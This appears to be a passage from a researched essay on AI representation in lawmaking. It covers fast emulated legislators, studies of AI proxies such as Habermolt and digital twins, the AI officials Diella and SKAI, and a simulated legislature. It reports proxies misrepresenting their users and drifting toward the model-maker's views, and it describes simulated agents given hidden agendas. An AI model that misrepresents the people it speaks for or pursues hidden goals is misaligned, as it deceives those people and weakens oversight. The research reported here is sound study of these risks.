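In anticipatory representation, members try to work out what voters will approve of at the next election. Fast members would have plenty of time to do this well. They would also have some reason to, because voters judge governments partly by results they can see without reading debates, such as prices and jobs. But reelection would be thousands of subjective years away. Nobody knows how much an emulation would care about such a distant reward, and human politicians often struggle to look past one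 election.

Selection is better suited to such a member. It works when the representative has her own reasons for doing what voters want and the voters know enough about her to see this. Mansbridge calls such a representative "gyroscopic" because she sets her own direction, and says that in the pure case voters don't need to do anything more after electing her. An emulation starts with the mind of the person voters chose, so what they learned about her character during her human career applies to the emulation on its first day. It may no longer apply after a few subjective centuries.

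Emulation might even help voters choose between candidates. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations they cannot distinguish from reality. He thinks this would make them unusually loyal in strange situations, since any of these might be a test. Before polling day, candidates could let copies of themselves go through simulated coups, epidemics and bribery attempts, and voters could learn how the copies behaved. Human candidates cannot offer such evidence, but producing it would put the copies through some horrible experiences.

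Threats may also do harm. Mansbridge cites an experiment in which people solved puzzles in three sessions. The experimenter paid one group, but only in the second session. In the third, that group solved fewer puzzles than people who had never been paid, which suggests that the reward had weakened their interest in the task. If legislators react in the same way, one who works for the public good because she believes in it may do worse under close control. Solving puzzles is very different from legislating, but the point may still apply to some degree to a member who could not look forward to re-election anyway.

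But Mansbridge attaches conditions to selection that a fast body would find hard to meet. She wants good public deliberation when voters first choose, and an easy way to remove representatives who turn out badly. At high speed, a bad choice would do far more harm than usual. Take a politician who abuses her office once in 200 years of service, on average. In a human career of 20 years, she would most likely retire with a clean record. In one four-year term at a thousand times human speed, she would abuse her office about 20 times.

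Selection also needs some monitoring to stop standards from slipping. Mansbridge thinks this need not be constant, and that citizens and interest groups can often raise the alarm when they notice wrongdoing. But slow citizens would usually notice too late. She also points to monitoring among colleagues who care about their profession's standards or reputation. Speed would not weaken this kind of monitoring, because fellow members would work at the same pace as the wrongdoer and could catch her within a subjective day. However, they would be less useful against faults they all shared, such as a habit of not consulting the public.

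Mansbridge's last requirement is two-way communication between representatives and the public. A representative can explain her decisions, as the United States Supreme Court does in its opinions, and a fast body could publish explanations at any speed. But Mansbridge also wants the public to question those explanations and teach representatives about life outside the chamber. Otherwise even well-meaning representatives make mistakes because they lack local knowledge, and citizens get used to leaving everything to them. A chamber running a thousand times faster than humans would hold few such conversations with ordinary people. This weakens the case for relying on selection alone, because voters who chose an excellent member would still have little chance to tell her what she was getting wrong.

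### One vote, many copies

It isn't obvious that voters who elect a politician have also elected her emulation. On the selection model they probably have, because they chose her for her character and the emulation starts with the same character. On the authorization view it depends on the procedure, because being very like an elected member does not entitle anyone to her seat. Her identical twin, for example, could not vote in her place when she was ill. The simplest answer is to put the matter on the ballot. If the law said that the winner's emulation would take office, and voters knew this, they would clearly have authorized it.

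Voters who authorize one copy of a member have not authorized ten. If a winner could fill ten seats or cast ten votes by copying herself, her constituents would have ten times the influence of their neighbours, and members would compete to copy themselves. Copies that shared a single vote would avoid this. They could divide up the reading, sit on several committees at once and then agree on a position, much as a member's staff help her now. If Hanson is right that copies of one person (a "clan") would trust each other more than families do, she might trust them more than any staff.

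That trust is also a reason to keep copies from holding several seats, even if voters approved. Ten copies would tend to make the same mistakes, so their ten votes would carry little more information than one. They might also be lenient with each other, and monitoring by colleagues is one of the few checks that still work at high speed. Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of emulated cities, with high lobbying costs, and that cities may try many policies to limit them. Limiting each clan to one seat would be an obvious start, though it wouldn't stop clans from forming alliances.

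A member whom voters remove could return as an earlier copy of herself. Suppose that voters throw her out over a scandal in her two-thousandth subjective year, and her party starts up a copy saved on the day of her first election. This copy has done nothing wrong and doesn't know about the scandal, but she has the same character that voters originally liked and that led to the scandal. If she may stand again, the politician loses only her memories of office when she is removed, and the threat of removal becomes even weaker. A stricter law could bar every copy made from the same person, though this would punish some for what others did. That seems acceptable, since holding office is a privilege and voters could always lift the bar.

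### Voters at different speeds

This section has so far considered only slow voters, but a country with emulated legislators would probably have emulated citizens too. To a citizen who also ran at *s* = 1,000, the chamber would seem to work at a normal pace. She could follow debates, write to her member and get an answer the next subjective day. All the contact that Burke and Mansbridge ask for would be possible, but only for citizens who ran about that fast.

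A small fast minority could easily crowd out everyone else. If 1 percent of a million citizens ran at a thousand times human speed, and each citizen wrote to a member once per subjective year, the slow 99 percent would send 990,000 letters in a calendar year and the fast 1 percent would send 10 million. Even a member who gave every letter equal attention would spend 91 percent of her reading time on the minority. The fast citizens' letters would also be more useful to her, because they would be about this week's amendments.

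Slow citizens might have virtual representation of the kind Burke saw in Birmingham. A fast pensioner who lobbied for better pensions would help slow pensioners too. This would fail wherever the two groups disagreed, and they would certainly disagree about pace, such as how long a public consultation should last.

Election dates would also divide fast and slow citizens. If elections were held every four calendar years, most fast citizens would never vote during their working lives, assuming Hanson is right that minds last a few subjective centuries. Slow citizens would have to vote most days of the week if elections were instead held every four years of the fast citizens' subjective time. The two groups could vote on separate timetables for separate seats, and geography might make this easier. Hanson expects emulations to cluster at certain speeds, each about eight times the next, and cities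 to separate into districts by speed. Ordinary local constituencies would then divide voters by speed without anyone planning it. Slow districts would at least have their own members, and a slow citizen living in a fast district could look to them for what Mansbridge calls surrogate representation, in which a legislator speaks for people outside her constituency.

Somebody would still have to decide how much each vote counts. Hanson doubts that one vote per emulation would work, because emulations can be copied. A citizen who can afford to run at *s* = 1,000 can instead afford 1,000 copies at human speed. Under equal voting, she could go from one vote to 1,000 by splitting into copies before an election. If votes counted in proportion to speed, her total weight would be 1,000 either way, so she would gain nothing from copying.

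Such speed-weighted voting would need the intrusive monitoring that Hanson warns of, because emulations can change speed temporarily. Officials would have to measure everyone's speed over long periods to stop people from speeding up just for election day. They would also have to search private computers for minds that claimed to be running faster than they were. By tracking each citizen's thinking speed hour by hour, the state would also learn a great deal else about them.

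Political equality is a more basic objection. Speed costs money, so weighting votes by speed comes close to selling them. In a country of 50 million humans and 100,000 emulations running a thousand times faster, this weighting would give the emulations two-thirds of the votes, though they would be only 0.2 percent of the population. Their best argument would be that they had more at stake, because they would live through a thousand years of a bad law that lasted one year, but democracies don't generally weight votes by stake. A 20-year-old will probably live under a new law for much longer than an 80-year-old, but each has one vote.

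Giving each emulation one vote would not protect the humans either. The same 100,000 emulations could split into 100 million running at human speed and still hold two-thirds of the votes. To prevent that, a country would have to limit copying or make all copies of an original person share a single vote. Sharing seems the better rule for copies made the week before an election, since they still agree about nearly everything. It is much harder to defend when a thousand copies separated centuries ago in subjective time and now have different work, friends and politics, because each would get only a thousandth of a vote.

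## How faithfully do today's AI proxies speak for people?

Disputes about copied voters can wait until somebody builds an emulation, but AI proxies already exist, and researchers have begun to measure how faithfully they speak for people. Their faithfulness depends on the task. A proxy standing in for a nurse in a debate on the pension age may have to predict how she would vote on a bill she has never seen. It may also have to argue for her, which means spotting what she would dislike in a draft and saying so. When another member makes a good point, the proxy should change its position only if she would have changed hers.

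Researchers have tested proxies many times on prediction and a few times on arguing, but have only recently started to compare how proxies and people change their minds. A fast body would rely heavily on proxies changing their minds as the people they represent would, because its members would hear a great deal of argument before the nurse could tell her proxy anything new.

### Leaving the outcome unchanged

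Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) give the most exact definition of a faithful proxy in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They say a proxy represents someone if the group reaches an equivalent outcome with the proxy in her place. They also considered a simpler standard, the clone, which would say everything the person might say, with the same probability, in every situation. They think this standard is too strict because a proxy need not copy her spelling mistakes if these never affect a decision. They also think it is too lax about small errors in single replies, which can build up over several rounds as other members respond to them.

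They therefore compare results. Let π stand for the way the members of a group really behave, and π′ for the same group with proxies in some or all of the seats. Let τ be the decision procedure, ω the outcome, and *Q* a score of how much each member likes that outcome. Then

discrepancy = max over τ and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(ω)] with π , E[*Q*(ω)] with π′ )

where E is the average over many runs and *L* measures the distance between the two sets of scores. The maximum runs over every procedure and every scoring rule that the proxy is supposed to cope with, so the figure describes the worst case. A perfect proxy has a discrepancy of zero. A proxy that does well when members simply vote might still do badly when they bargain.

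The definition suits a small committee better than a huge assembly. One vote among 50 million almost never decides anything, so if researchers replaced only one citizen, even a proxy that voted at random would pass. Replacing everyone at once is a harder test, but errors in opposite directions could cancel out, and the assembly would then reach the right result while misrepresenting many citizens.

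Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the idea on a written consensus-finding exercise. In groups of three to five, people in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to tax large fortunes. A language model turned the opinions into a draft statement, the participants criticised it, and the model revised it. The data covered 2,290 people and 1,662 exercises. Jarrett's team fine-tuned two language models (trained them further on examples) to write the critiques. One had 1 billion parameters and the other had 30 billion. The researchers used 1,828 of the participants for training and the other 462, who had answered different questions, for testing.

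Whether the fine-tuned proxies wrote one participant's critique or the whole group's, the people they replaced would have liked the revised statement about as much as the original one. Models without the extra training did significantly worse. A person's opinions and critiques on other questions helped a proxy far more than her age, income or party did. One participant favoured a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller fine-tuned proxy only agreed with the draft, while the larger one also raised the same concern.

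This tests how well a proxy can argue for someone, and the proxies had a lot of help, since they could read the participant's own opinion on the question and wrote only the critique that followed. Jarrett and colleagues used another model to estimate how much each person would agree with the new statements instead of asking them, and they say that future work should check with humans. They also noticed that the drafting model tended to ignore unusual critiques, which may be why a single poor proxy did little damage. If so, a lone dissenter's proxy could have written almost anything without changing the result.

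### Predicting an answer

A proxy in a legislature would often have to start without knowing the citizen's opinion on the matter at hand. Researchers call a model built to answer as a particular person would a "digital twin". In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built such agents from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), these agents reached a normalized accuracy of 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. The normalized score is the agent's accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later, so a score of 1 would mean that the agent matched a person's answers as well as she matched them herself. Agents that knew only a person's demographic details scored 0.74, so the interviews added only 0.09.

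Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a much broader test. They took 1,784 Americans who had already answered over 500 questions about themselves and gave each person's answers to a language model, which acted as that person's twin. They then put new questions to both the people and their twins. The 19 studies covered 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. If a person picks 5 on a seven-point scale and her twin picks 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins reproduce differences between people, such as whether people who give higher answers have twins that also give higher answers.

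| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

A digital twin, meaning a model given hundreds of a person's answers, was only slightly more accurate than a model that knew nothing about her. It was 0.002 more accurate than a model given only her demographics, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra information did help the model tell people apart, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.20, and the twins did worse than usual on politics.

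The errors of poor proxies would cancel out in an assembly of millions only if those errors were independent, and the twins' errors were not. The twins were more willing than their humans to pay taxes for everyone's health care, and more comfortable with algorithms making hiring decisions. On a typical question, their average answer was about a third of a standard deviation away from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average of all the twins was therefore about as good a guide to public opinion as a random sample of ten people. Adding more twins would not improve it, since they would share the same bias. The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics, so a chamber of such proxies would serve those citizens best.

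Most of these results come from a model released in April 2025, and AI has improved a lot since. But it isn't clear that more capable models are better at imitating a particular person. Peng and colleagues got no better results overall from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and one of the faults they found was that twins reason too well and know too much. A more recent study of personality questionnaires, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), also found that predictions often stay close to the population average, which can give a low error on most people without representing any of them as individuals.

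Results for concrete policy choices are more encouraging. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data from a website where 267 Brazilians made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals during the 2022 presidential election. The proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. He fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants and had them predict the other half's choices. The best model was right 77 percent of the time.

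He also compared the models with a party-line rule, which assumes that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose one of Lula's proposals over one that was not in his programme, the models predicted this at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the rule. The models also correctly predicted 65 to 77 percent of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction. This supports letting proxies take a separate position on each policy.

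But the models predicted the choices of people in the test half from details such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning, without any data on those people's earlier choices. Two left-wing graduates of the same age, sex and city would have had identical proxies. The models were more accurate for left-wing and college-educated participants. Some models also changed their answers in over 30 percent of cases when Gudiño-Rosero swapped the order of the two proposals. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may be more consistent.

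The same models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. A random sample of 5 percent, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267 participants. When a model trained on that sample predicted the choices of more participants, the figure rose to about 75 percent. A government could use this to learn more from a small survey without claiming that the model represents any particular citizen.

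### Arguing for someone who is absent

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe the nearest thing yet to a working assembly of AI proxies. Habermolt is a public website on which proxies debate political and ethical questions for their users. When Low and colleagues wrote about it in May 2026, it had 159 proxies, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates. It works in five steps:

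1. The proxy interviews its user and writes what it learns into a memory, which is a plain text document.
2. At intervals that the user sets, the proxy looks through the open debates, joins those it thinks it knows enough about, and writes a short opinion from memory. The user can also send it to a particular debate, and then it interviews her on the topic first.
3. The proxies read each other's opinions, and any of them can propose a consensus statement.
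4. Each proxy ranks all the statements, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner.
5. The user can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking or a proposed statement at any time, and the site recalculates the result.

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every other one wins. If the results form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories. It rates each chain by its narrowest victory and ranks the statement with the stronger chains higher. If a new statement arrives after a proxy has voted, the site puts it in the middle of that proxy's ranking until the proxy returns.

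The opinions that proxies wrote from memory were suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the opinions within a debate were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions written from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Proxies that users ran on their own software, presumably with a variety of models, were just as similar (0.747), so the problem probably does not come from one company's model. Opinions from proxies with more information about their users were, if anything, slightly closer to the rest.

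Similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong, since the users may really have agreed. Also, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. But a comparison with real citizens makes genuine agreement a less likely explanation. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave a Korean survey to AI characters with detailed life stories. Two characters of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people matched in the same way. A chamber of such proxies might agree quickly just because it left out most of the public's disagreements.

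Users could have corrected this by editing what their proxies wrote, but of the 91 people whose proxies had submitted an opinion on the site, only 8 ever revised one. A weekly email even showed each user the recent action that another model rated most likely to misrepresent her. Perhaps the others were satisfied. The site's creators offer another explanation in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*. They think that people won't bother to check a proxy when the result changes nothing, and that a proxy nobody corrects ends up reflecting the company that built its model.

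The corrections that users did make show what proxies get wrong. Some proxies had overstated a view, and one user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others had taken one side when the user wanted to mention both, or had written in jargon that the user could not follow. When one user objected that Soviet central planning had failed, the proxy conceded the point but still favoured a world government, and the user gave up. Even successful corrections applied only to future debates, so users had to find and fix similar mistakes in old ones themselves. In a body running a thousand times faster than its citizens, each weekly email would have to cover 19 subjective years of such mistakes.

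The interview can also create the view it is meant to record. The creators give the example of a debate on banning social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards a ban if the proxy asks about children's mental health, and against it if the proxy asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Opinion pollsters face the same problem, but they can publish their questions and ask everyone the same ones, whereas each proxy chooses its own.

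### Agreement and detail

A legislature has to produce text that officials can apply, but Low and colleagues found that statements with wide support tended to be vague. They compared ten ways of producing a statement for each of ten debates. Two language models judged whether each proxy's user would prefer the statement to one a model had written in a single step. They also graded each statement's usability from 1, for a bare principle ("We must prioritise ethical AI"), to 5, for text that reads like legislation.

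Habermolt's own method won 62 percent of these comparisons according to one judge and 93 percent according to the other, but its usability grades were only 2.2 and 1.5. When the researchers told a model to write something specific, the grades rose to 3.9 and 2.9. Support then fell to 26 percent according to the first judge but only to 87 percent according to the second, so being specific reduced support either a lot or very little. Some loss makes sense, because a deadline or a sum of money gives people something to object to, but measuring it would require asking the users themselves.

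Low and colleagues suggest rewriting the winning statement to be more specific. The chamber would then adopt details that no proxy had ranked, unless it voted again on the new text. A fast chamber would have time for many rounds of rewriting and voting.

A second test of arguing used Swiss party politics. Gudiño-Rosero built proxies for 138 lawmakers from six parties, using their votes and speeches and their parties' documents from 2003 to 2023. Each proxy wrote a position on measures that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. It started from the lawmaker's recorded vote, so it did not have to guess which side she was on. A mediating model then drafted a short statement for the party and revised it over five rounds of comments from the proxies. The study tested whether the final statement represented more of the party's internal factions than its official press release did. A faction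 counted as represented if its proxies gave the text an average of at least 3.75 out of 5 for representing their views.

The proxies' statement clearly did better in 47 of 62 cases. However, the same proxies graded both texts, and they had helped draft only one of them. The correlation between their grades for the press releases and grades based on the lawmakers' later speeches in parliament was 0.68 for the Social Democrats, but only 0.25 for The Centre and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. When Gudiño-Rosero used those speeches to grade both texts, the proxies' statement still did better in 29 of 42 cases.

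Press releases also have a different purpose, since a party campaigning in a referendum may prefer to hide its divisions. The Centre's release against a climate fund warned that the fund could cost up to 9.5 billion francs a year. The proxies' statement covered more concerns, including the burden on cantons and local authorities, but gave no figures. The consensus statements on Habermolt were similarly broader but less detailed.

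### What people would tell their proxies

So far the fault has lain with the models, but a proxy also depends on what its owner is willing to explain. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, study this with game theory. In their model, two people each have a preferred outcome θ, and the AI starts with a general guess μ about what people want. If someone explains a certain amount to her proxy, it will on average express

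λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as she explains more. The group adopts the average of what the two proxies express. Each person wants a result near her own preference, but explaining takes time and effort.

For example, suppose that Alice wants to spend 9 million on a park, Bob wants to spend 6 million, and the AI's guess for anyone is 5 million. If they met in person and split the difference, they would spend 7.5 million. Now suppose they use proxies instead. Alice explains enough for λ = 0.5, so her proxy asks for 7 million. Bob explains nothing, so his proxy asks for 5 million. Splitting the difference now gives 6 million, which is exactly what Bob wanted and 3 million less than Alice wanted. If explaining takes enough effort, neither has any reason to say more.

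The general results follow this pattern. Nobody explains herself fully, which follows partly from the assumption that a complete explanation would take infinite effort. Taken together, the two people never get closer to what they want through proxies than by taking part directly, but one can do better while the other does worse. Proxies can still be worthwhile overall if taking part in person is burdensome enough.

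People on opposite sides of the AI's guess explain more than people on the same side, because each fears that the other will pull the result away from their own view. People on the same side rely on each other to explain. This could hurt minorities in particular. If a thousand people share an unusual view that the AI would never guess, each may leave the explaining to the rest, and their proxies will then express a much more ordinary view. The model has only two people, but the temptation to leave the explaining to others should be stronger in a large assembly, where one well-informed proxy barely changes the result. Citizens whose views match the AI's guess would be well represented without explaining anything.

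### Changing one's mind

None of the tests so far shows whether a proxy responds to arguments as its owner would. The Swiss proxies kept their positions fixed. Habermolt lets users revise opinions, but a revision doesn't show whether the user is correcting a mistake or has changed her mind.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) draws on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. They then told eight language models to play the poster and judge each reply. The models were wrong in 41 to 46 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Some were persuaded too easily and others not easily enough, but they agreed with each other considerably more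 than with the humans. People were more open to replies that brought in something new, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

The models had read only one post by each person, and a human stranger might not have done much better. A proxy that knew its owner well could better judge what would persuade her. Jang and colleagues tried something closer to this with a real citizens' panel that met in South Korea in 2017 to discuss the future of two nuclear reactors. They built AI agents from survey answers that 498 people had given before the panel met, and had the agents debate the same question. The agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions later changed.

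Their other experiments suggest why. They ran three-round debates among six agents, three on each side, and between 35 and 50 percent of the agents changed sides. Much of this movement also happened when no agent could hear the other side. The researchers repeated the debates with each agent able to read only its own earlier speeches, and in five of the six models they tested, the sides ended up almost exactly as they had in the real debates.

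Reading the debates would not have revealed this. Two other models graded the speeches for reasoning, respect and responsiveness, and by their grades the agents answered each other more as the rounds went on. But debates in which no agent changed its position scored at least as well on nearly every measure as those in which many did. A citizen who read a sample of a proxy chamber's record might see thoughtful, courteous exchanges that had little influence on the result.

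These were recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, but the researchers had switched off their step-by-step reasoning, so repeating the experiment with it on may give better results. For now, small details of the set-up seem to matter more than the arguments. About half of the agents changed sides when nothing reminded them of their starting position, but far fewer did when the researchers added a single line restating it. Whoever wrote the instructions for a chamber of proxies could therefore make its members more or less likely to change sides, without knowing how readily the citizens they represent would have done so.

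## What has happened where AI systems were given official seats or a simulated legislature?

An AI official does not represent a particular citizen, so researchers cannot test it the way they test a proxy. The main questions are which decisions it may take, who is accountable for them and how good they turn out to be. Since September 2025, Albania has had an AI minister and Kazakhstan has had an AI member on the board of its sovereign wealth fund. The United Arab Emirates has since brought AI advisers into its cabinet. These systems have much less power than their titles suggest. None of them debates at high speed and then makes binding decisions, so the little evidence about how a legislature of AI systems might behave comes from simulations.

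### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens use e-Albania, the Albanian government's online portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. According to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption*, it was to manage and award all public tenders, in which private companies bid for government contracts. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Rama expected it to be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. The government did not explain what human oversight there would be.

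Parliament hardly discussed the matter. Opposition lawmakers banged on their tables and boycotted the vote, and the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber in a session that ended after 25 minutes (Fortune, 2025). The members who approved the programme could not have known how Diella would choose between two bids.

More than a year later, Diella's power over tenders is still mostly a promise. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described Diella as technically still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who had seen no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), Rama's position by August was that Diella would eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, which is much less than awarding them. The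 government had said that Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders. In September Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make the state more accountable and public services more accessible, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), although the original chatbot already served the second aim.

Diella's record therefore can't show whether an AI system would judge bids more honestly than a human minister. AKSHI, the agency that runs Albania's digital government, developed Diella with Microsoft and reports directly to Rama, as Anliker explained in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. They have charged the director and deputy director, but had not indicted anyone by August 2026. The contract for developing Diella was not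 among the suspect tenders.

Even if the officials are innocent, the case shows a weakness in Rama's argument. People can still bribe those who run a chatbot or decide which documents it sees, even though they can't bribe the chatbot itself. Officials who favor a company can also write requirements that only that company meets, so that even an honest evaluator, human or AI, will pick it.

A lawsuit gives some idea of who may be held responsible for Diella. The actor Anila Bisha had agreed to lend her face and voice to the e-Albania chatbot for a year, but they were then used for the AI minister as well. She asked for €1 million in damages. Shehu reports that she sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company that worked on the avatar, and Rama himself. She did not sue Diella, which has no money and whose scripts other people may write. The government denies wrongdoing.

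### Advisers and a board member

The United Arab Emirates, which also wants AI to speed up its lawmaking, planned to give its cabinet an AI advisory member from January 2026. On 2 September the cabinet approved a Cabinet AI Adviser System of 32 specialised assistants. Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, writes that the assistants will analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects, look up what other countries do, recommend a course, and work around the clock with ministers to follow up on decisions. Ministers still make the decisions and answer for them to the country's rulers, not to voters.

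Similar systems are spreading through the country's government. Two weeks later, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting with a platform of AI agents, which helped shape the discussion of public programmes, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). In November, the federal cabinet unveiled a platform for AI across government services, as The National reported in *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

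These advisers could save ministers a lot of preparation. The cabinet's discussion stays at human speed, which limits the gain but lets anyone who could follow the cabinet before still do so. The greater risk is that ministers with 32 assistants and a full agenda will get used to approving whatever the system recommends, and will be responsible for decisions they didn't really make.

Kazakhstan has formally gone further, because its AI system has a vote. The state holding company Samruk-Kazyna controls many of the country's largest oil, gas, uranium, railway and power businesses, and its 2021 revenue was equal to 14 percent of GDP, according to Smolina (2026) in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as a "digital independent member" of the fund's board of directors.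 Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and other decisions.

SKAI's single vote gives it little power. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members at the end of 2025, including SKAI and the prime minister, who chairs the board. If all seven humans vote and a simple majority decides, SKAI cannot carry a proposal that most of them oppose. It can at most turn a 4–3 vote into a tie. It could cast the deciding vote only if a human director abstained or was absent. The same list includes four independent directors, but SKAI is not among them, despite the wording of the announcement. The government is the fund's only shareholder, chooses the directors and receives the board's reports, so it is responsible for SKAI as it is for the other directors.

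SKAI first attended a board meeting in October 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). It reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 percent in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and would far exceed the annual plan. A finance officer could have reported the same. The official account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), does not mention a vote by SKAI. The board met 21 times in 2025 and considered 79 matters, so however fast SKAI works, how often it can vote is limited by how often the human directors can meet.

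The fund loaded all the board's documents since 2008 into SKAI. This could make its advice consistent with earlier decisions, but those decisions may be a poor model. On 1 December 2026 President Tokayev called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency" and alleged widespread corruption dating back to its previous managements. Three weeks earlier, investigators had detained the fund's chief executive on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. He had sat on the board with SKAI for more than a year. SKAI may not have missed anything, since an offence outside the boardroom might not show up in the board's papers.

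Outsiders would find it hard to judge SKAI's work. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would write its prompts and that the public would never learn how. Citizens could not follow its reasoning even at 21 meetings a year, so secrecy, like speed, can keep them from understanding how a decision-maker reaches its decisions.

SKAI was still a voting member in September 2026, according to *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre* (Grenada Chronicle, 2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report. The fund's report on 2025 describes it more modestly, as a platform the board uses in its work. The fund also has more than 35 AI agents for tasks such as procurement and legal work. It plans to extend them to the companies it owns, so that AI takes part in 70 percent of decisions within two years. Taking part could range from summarising a contract to choosing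 the supplier. If the agents made such choices, they would have far more influence than SKAI has through its single vote, even though they don't sit on any board.

### Candidates who promised to let an AI decide

Voters did not choose Diella, SKAI or the Emirati advisers, but in 2024 voters in two places could support a candidate who offered AI a role in politics, and few did. *For better lawmaking, should humans elect AI bots as lawmakers?* (Hersey, 2024) describes both campaigns. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, librarian Victor Miller ran for mayor and promised that VIC, a chatbot based on ChatGPT, would make all his decisions. Only a registered voter could run, so the ballot had to carry Miller's name. He won 327 votes and finished ahead of two other candidates.

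Miller argued that members of Congress receive 8,000 pages in the morning and vote on them in the afternoon, while an AI system can read everything. He has a point, since a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 278 hours to read 8,000 pages of 500 words each. But Congress divides the reading among many people, including thousands of staff, and a mayor of Cheyenne has less to read.

His promise would also have been hard to enforce. If he had won, he would have held the legal power, so he could have overruled VIC whenever he disliked its answer, or reworded the question to influence the answer. Miller has since tried to make the commitment firmer. He planned to run for the city council in 2026 as a "rationally bound delegate" who would use AI for every decision and give a tenth of his gross salary to an organisation he had founded to train similar candidates. A delegate usually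 follows instructions from constituents, but he would follow instructions from a machine instead.

AI Steve, which the businessman Steve Endacott put forward in Brighton at the 2024 British general election, was closer to the traditional model. Constituents would suggest policies to a chatbot, one panel of people would turn the suggestions into proposals, and a second panel would approve or reject them. Endacott would then represent the result in Parliament. Endacott, who received 179 votes, told Hersey that AI should "absolutely not" replace human lawmakers.

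Neither result is strong evidence of what voters think of AI in government. Only 9 percent of the constituency had heard of Endacott, according to his own polling, and independent or novelty candidates usually do badly whatever they propose.

AI has had more effect on lawmaking in Taiwan, where it holds no seat. Software on vTaiwan, a public consultation platform, analyses the positions of groups of participants and helps them look for agreement. Hersey credits the process with new rules on Uber and on trials of financial technology. Legislators can ignore its conclusions, which leaves them accountable for the law but also lets them consult people just for show.

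### A simulated legislature

Researchers can test a legislature of AI systems in a simulated country without putting a real one at risk. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a small society of 17 AI agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media outlet and a mediator. The simulation ran for ten rounds, each representing a legislative session. In the fourth, the government faced a 40 percent budget shortfall. In the ninth, it faced a severe water shortage and rumours that a council member was diverting water to political allies.

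The researchers gave the agents troubled characters. An agent might have grown up as the child of political prisoners and believe that only power matters. It might also have a hidden agenda and lose its composure when someone mentioned emergency powers. The language model DeepSeek-R1 played most of the parts, and GPT-4o played the mediator.

They then changed the rules under which these characters governed:

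- **Elections** used either first-past-the-post, in which the candidate with the most votes wins, or proportional representation.
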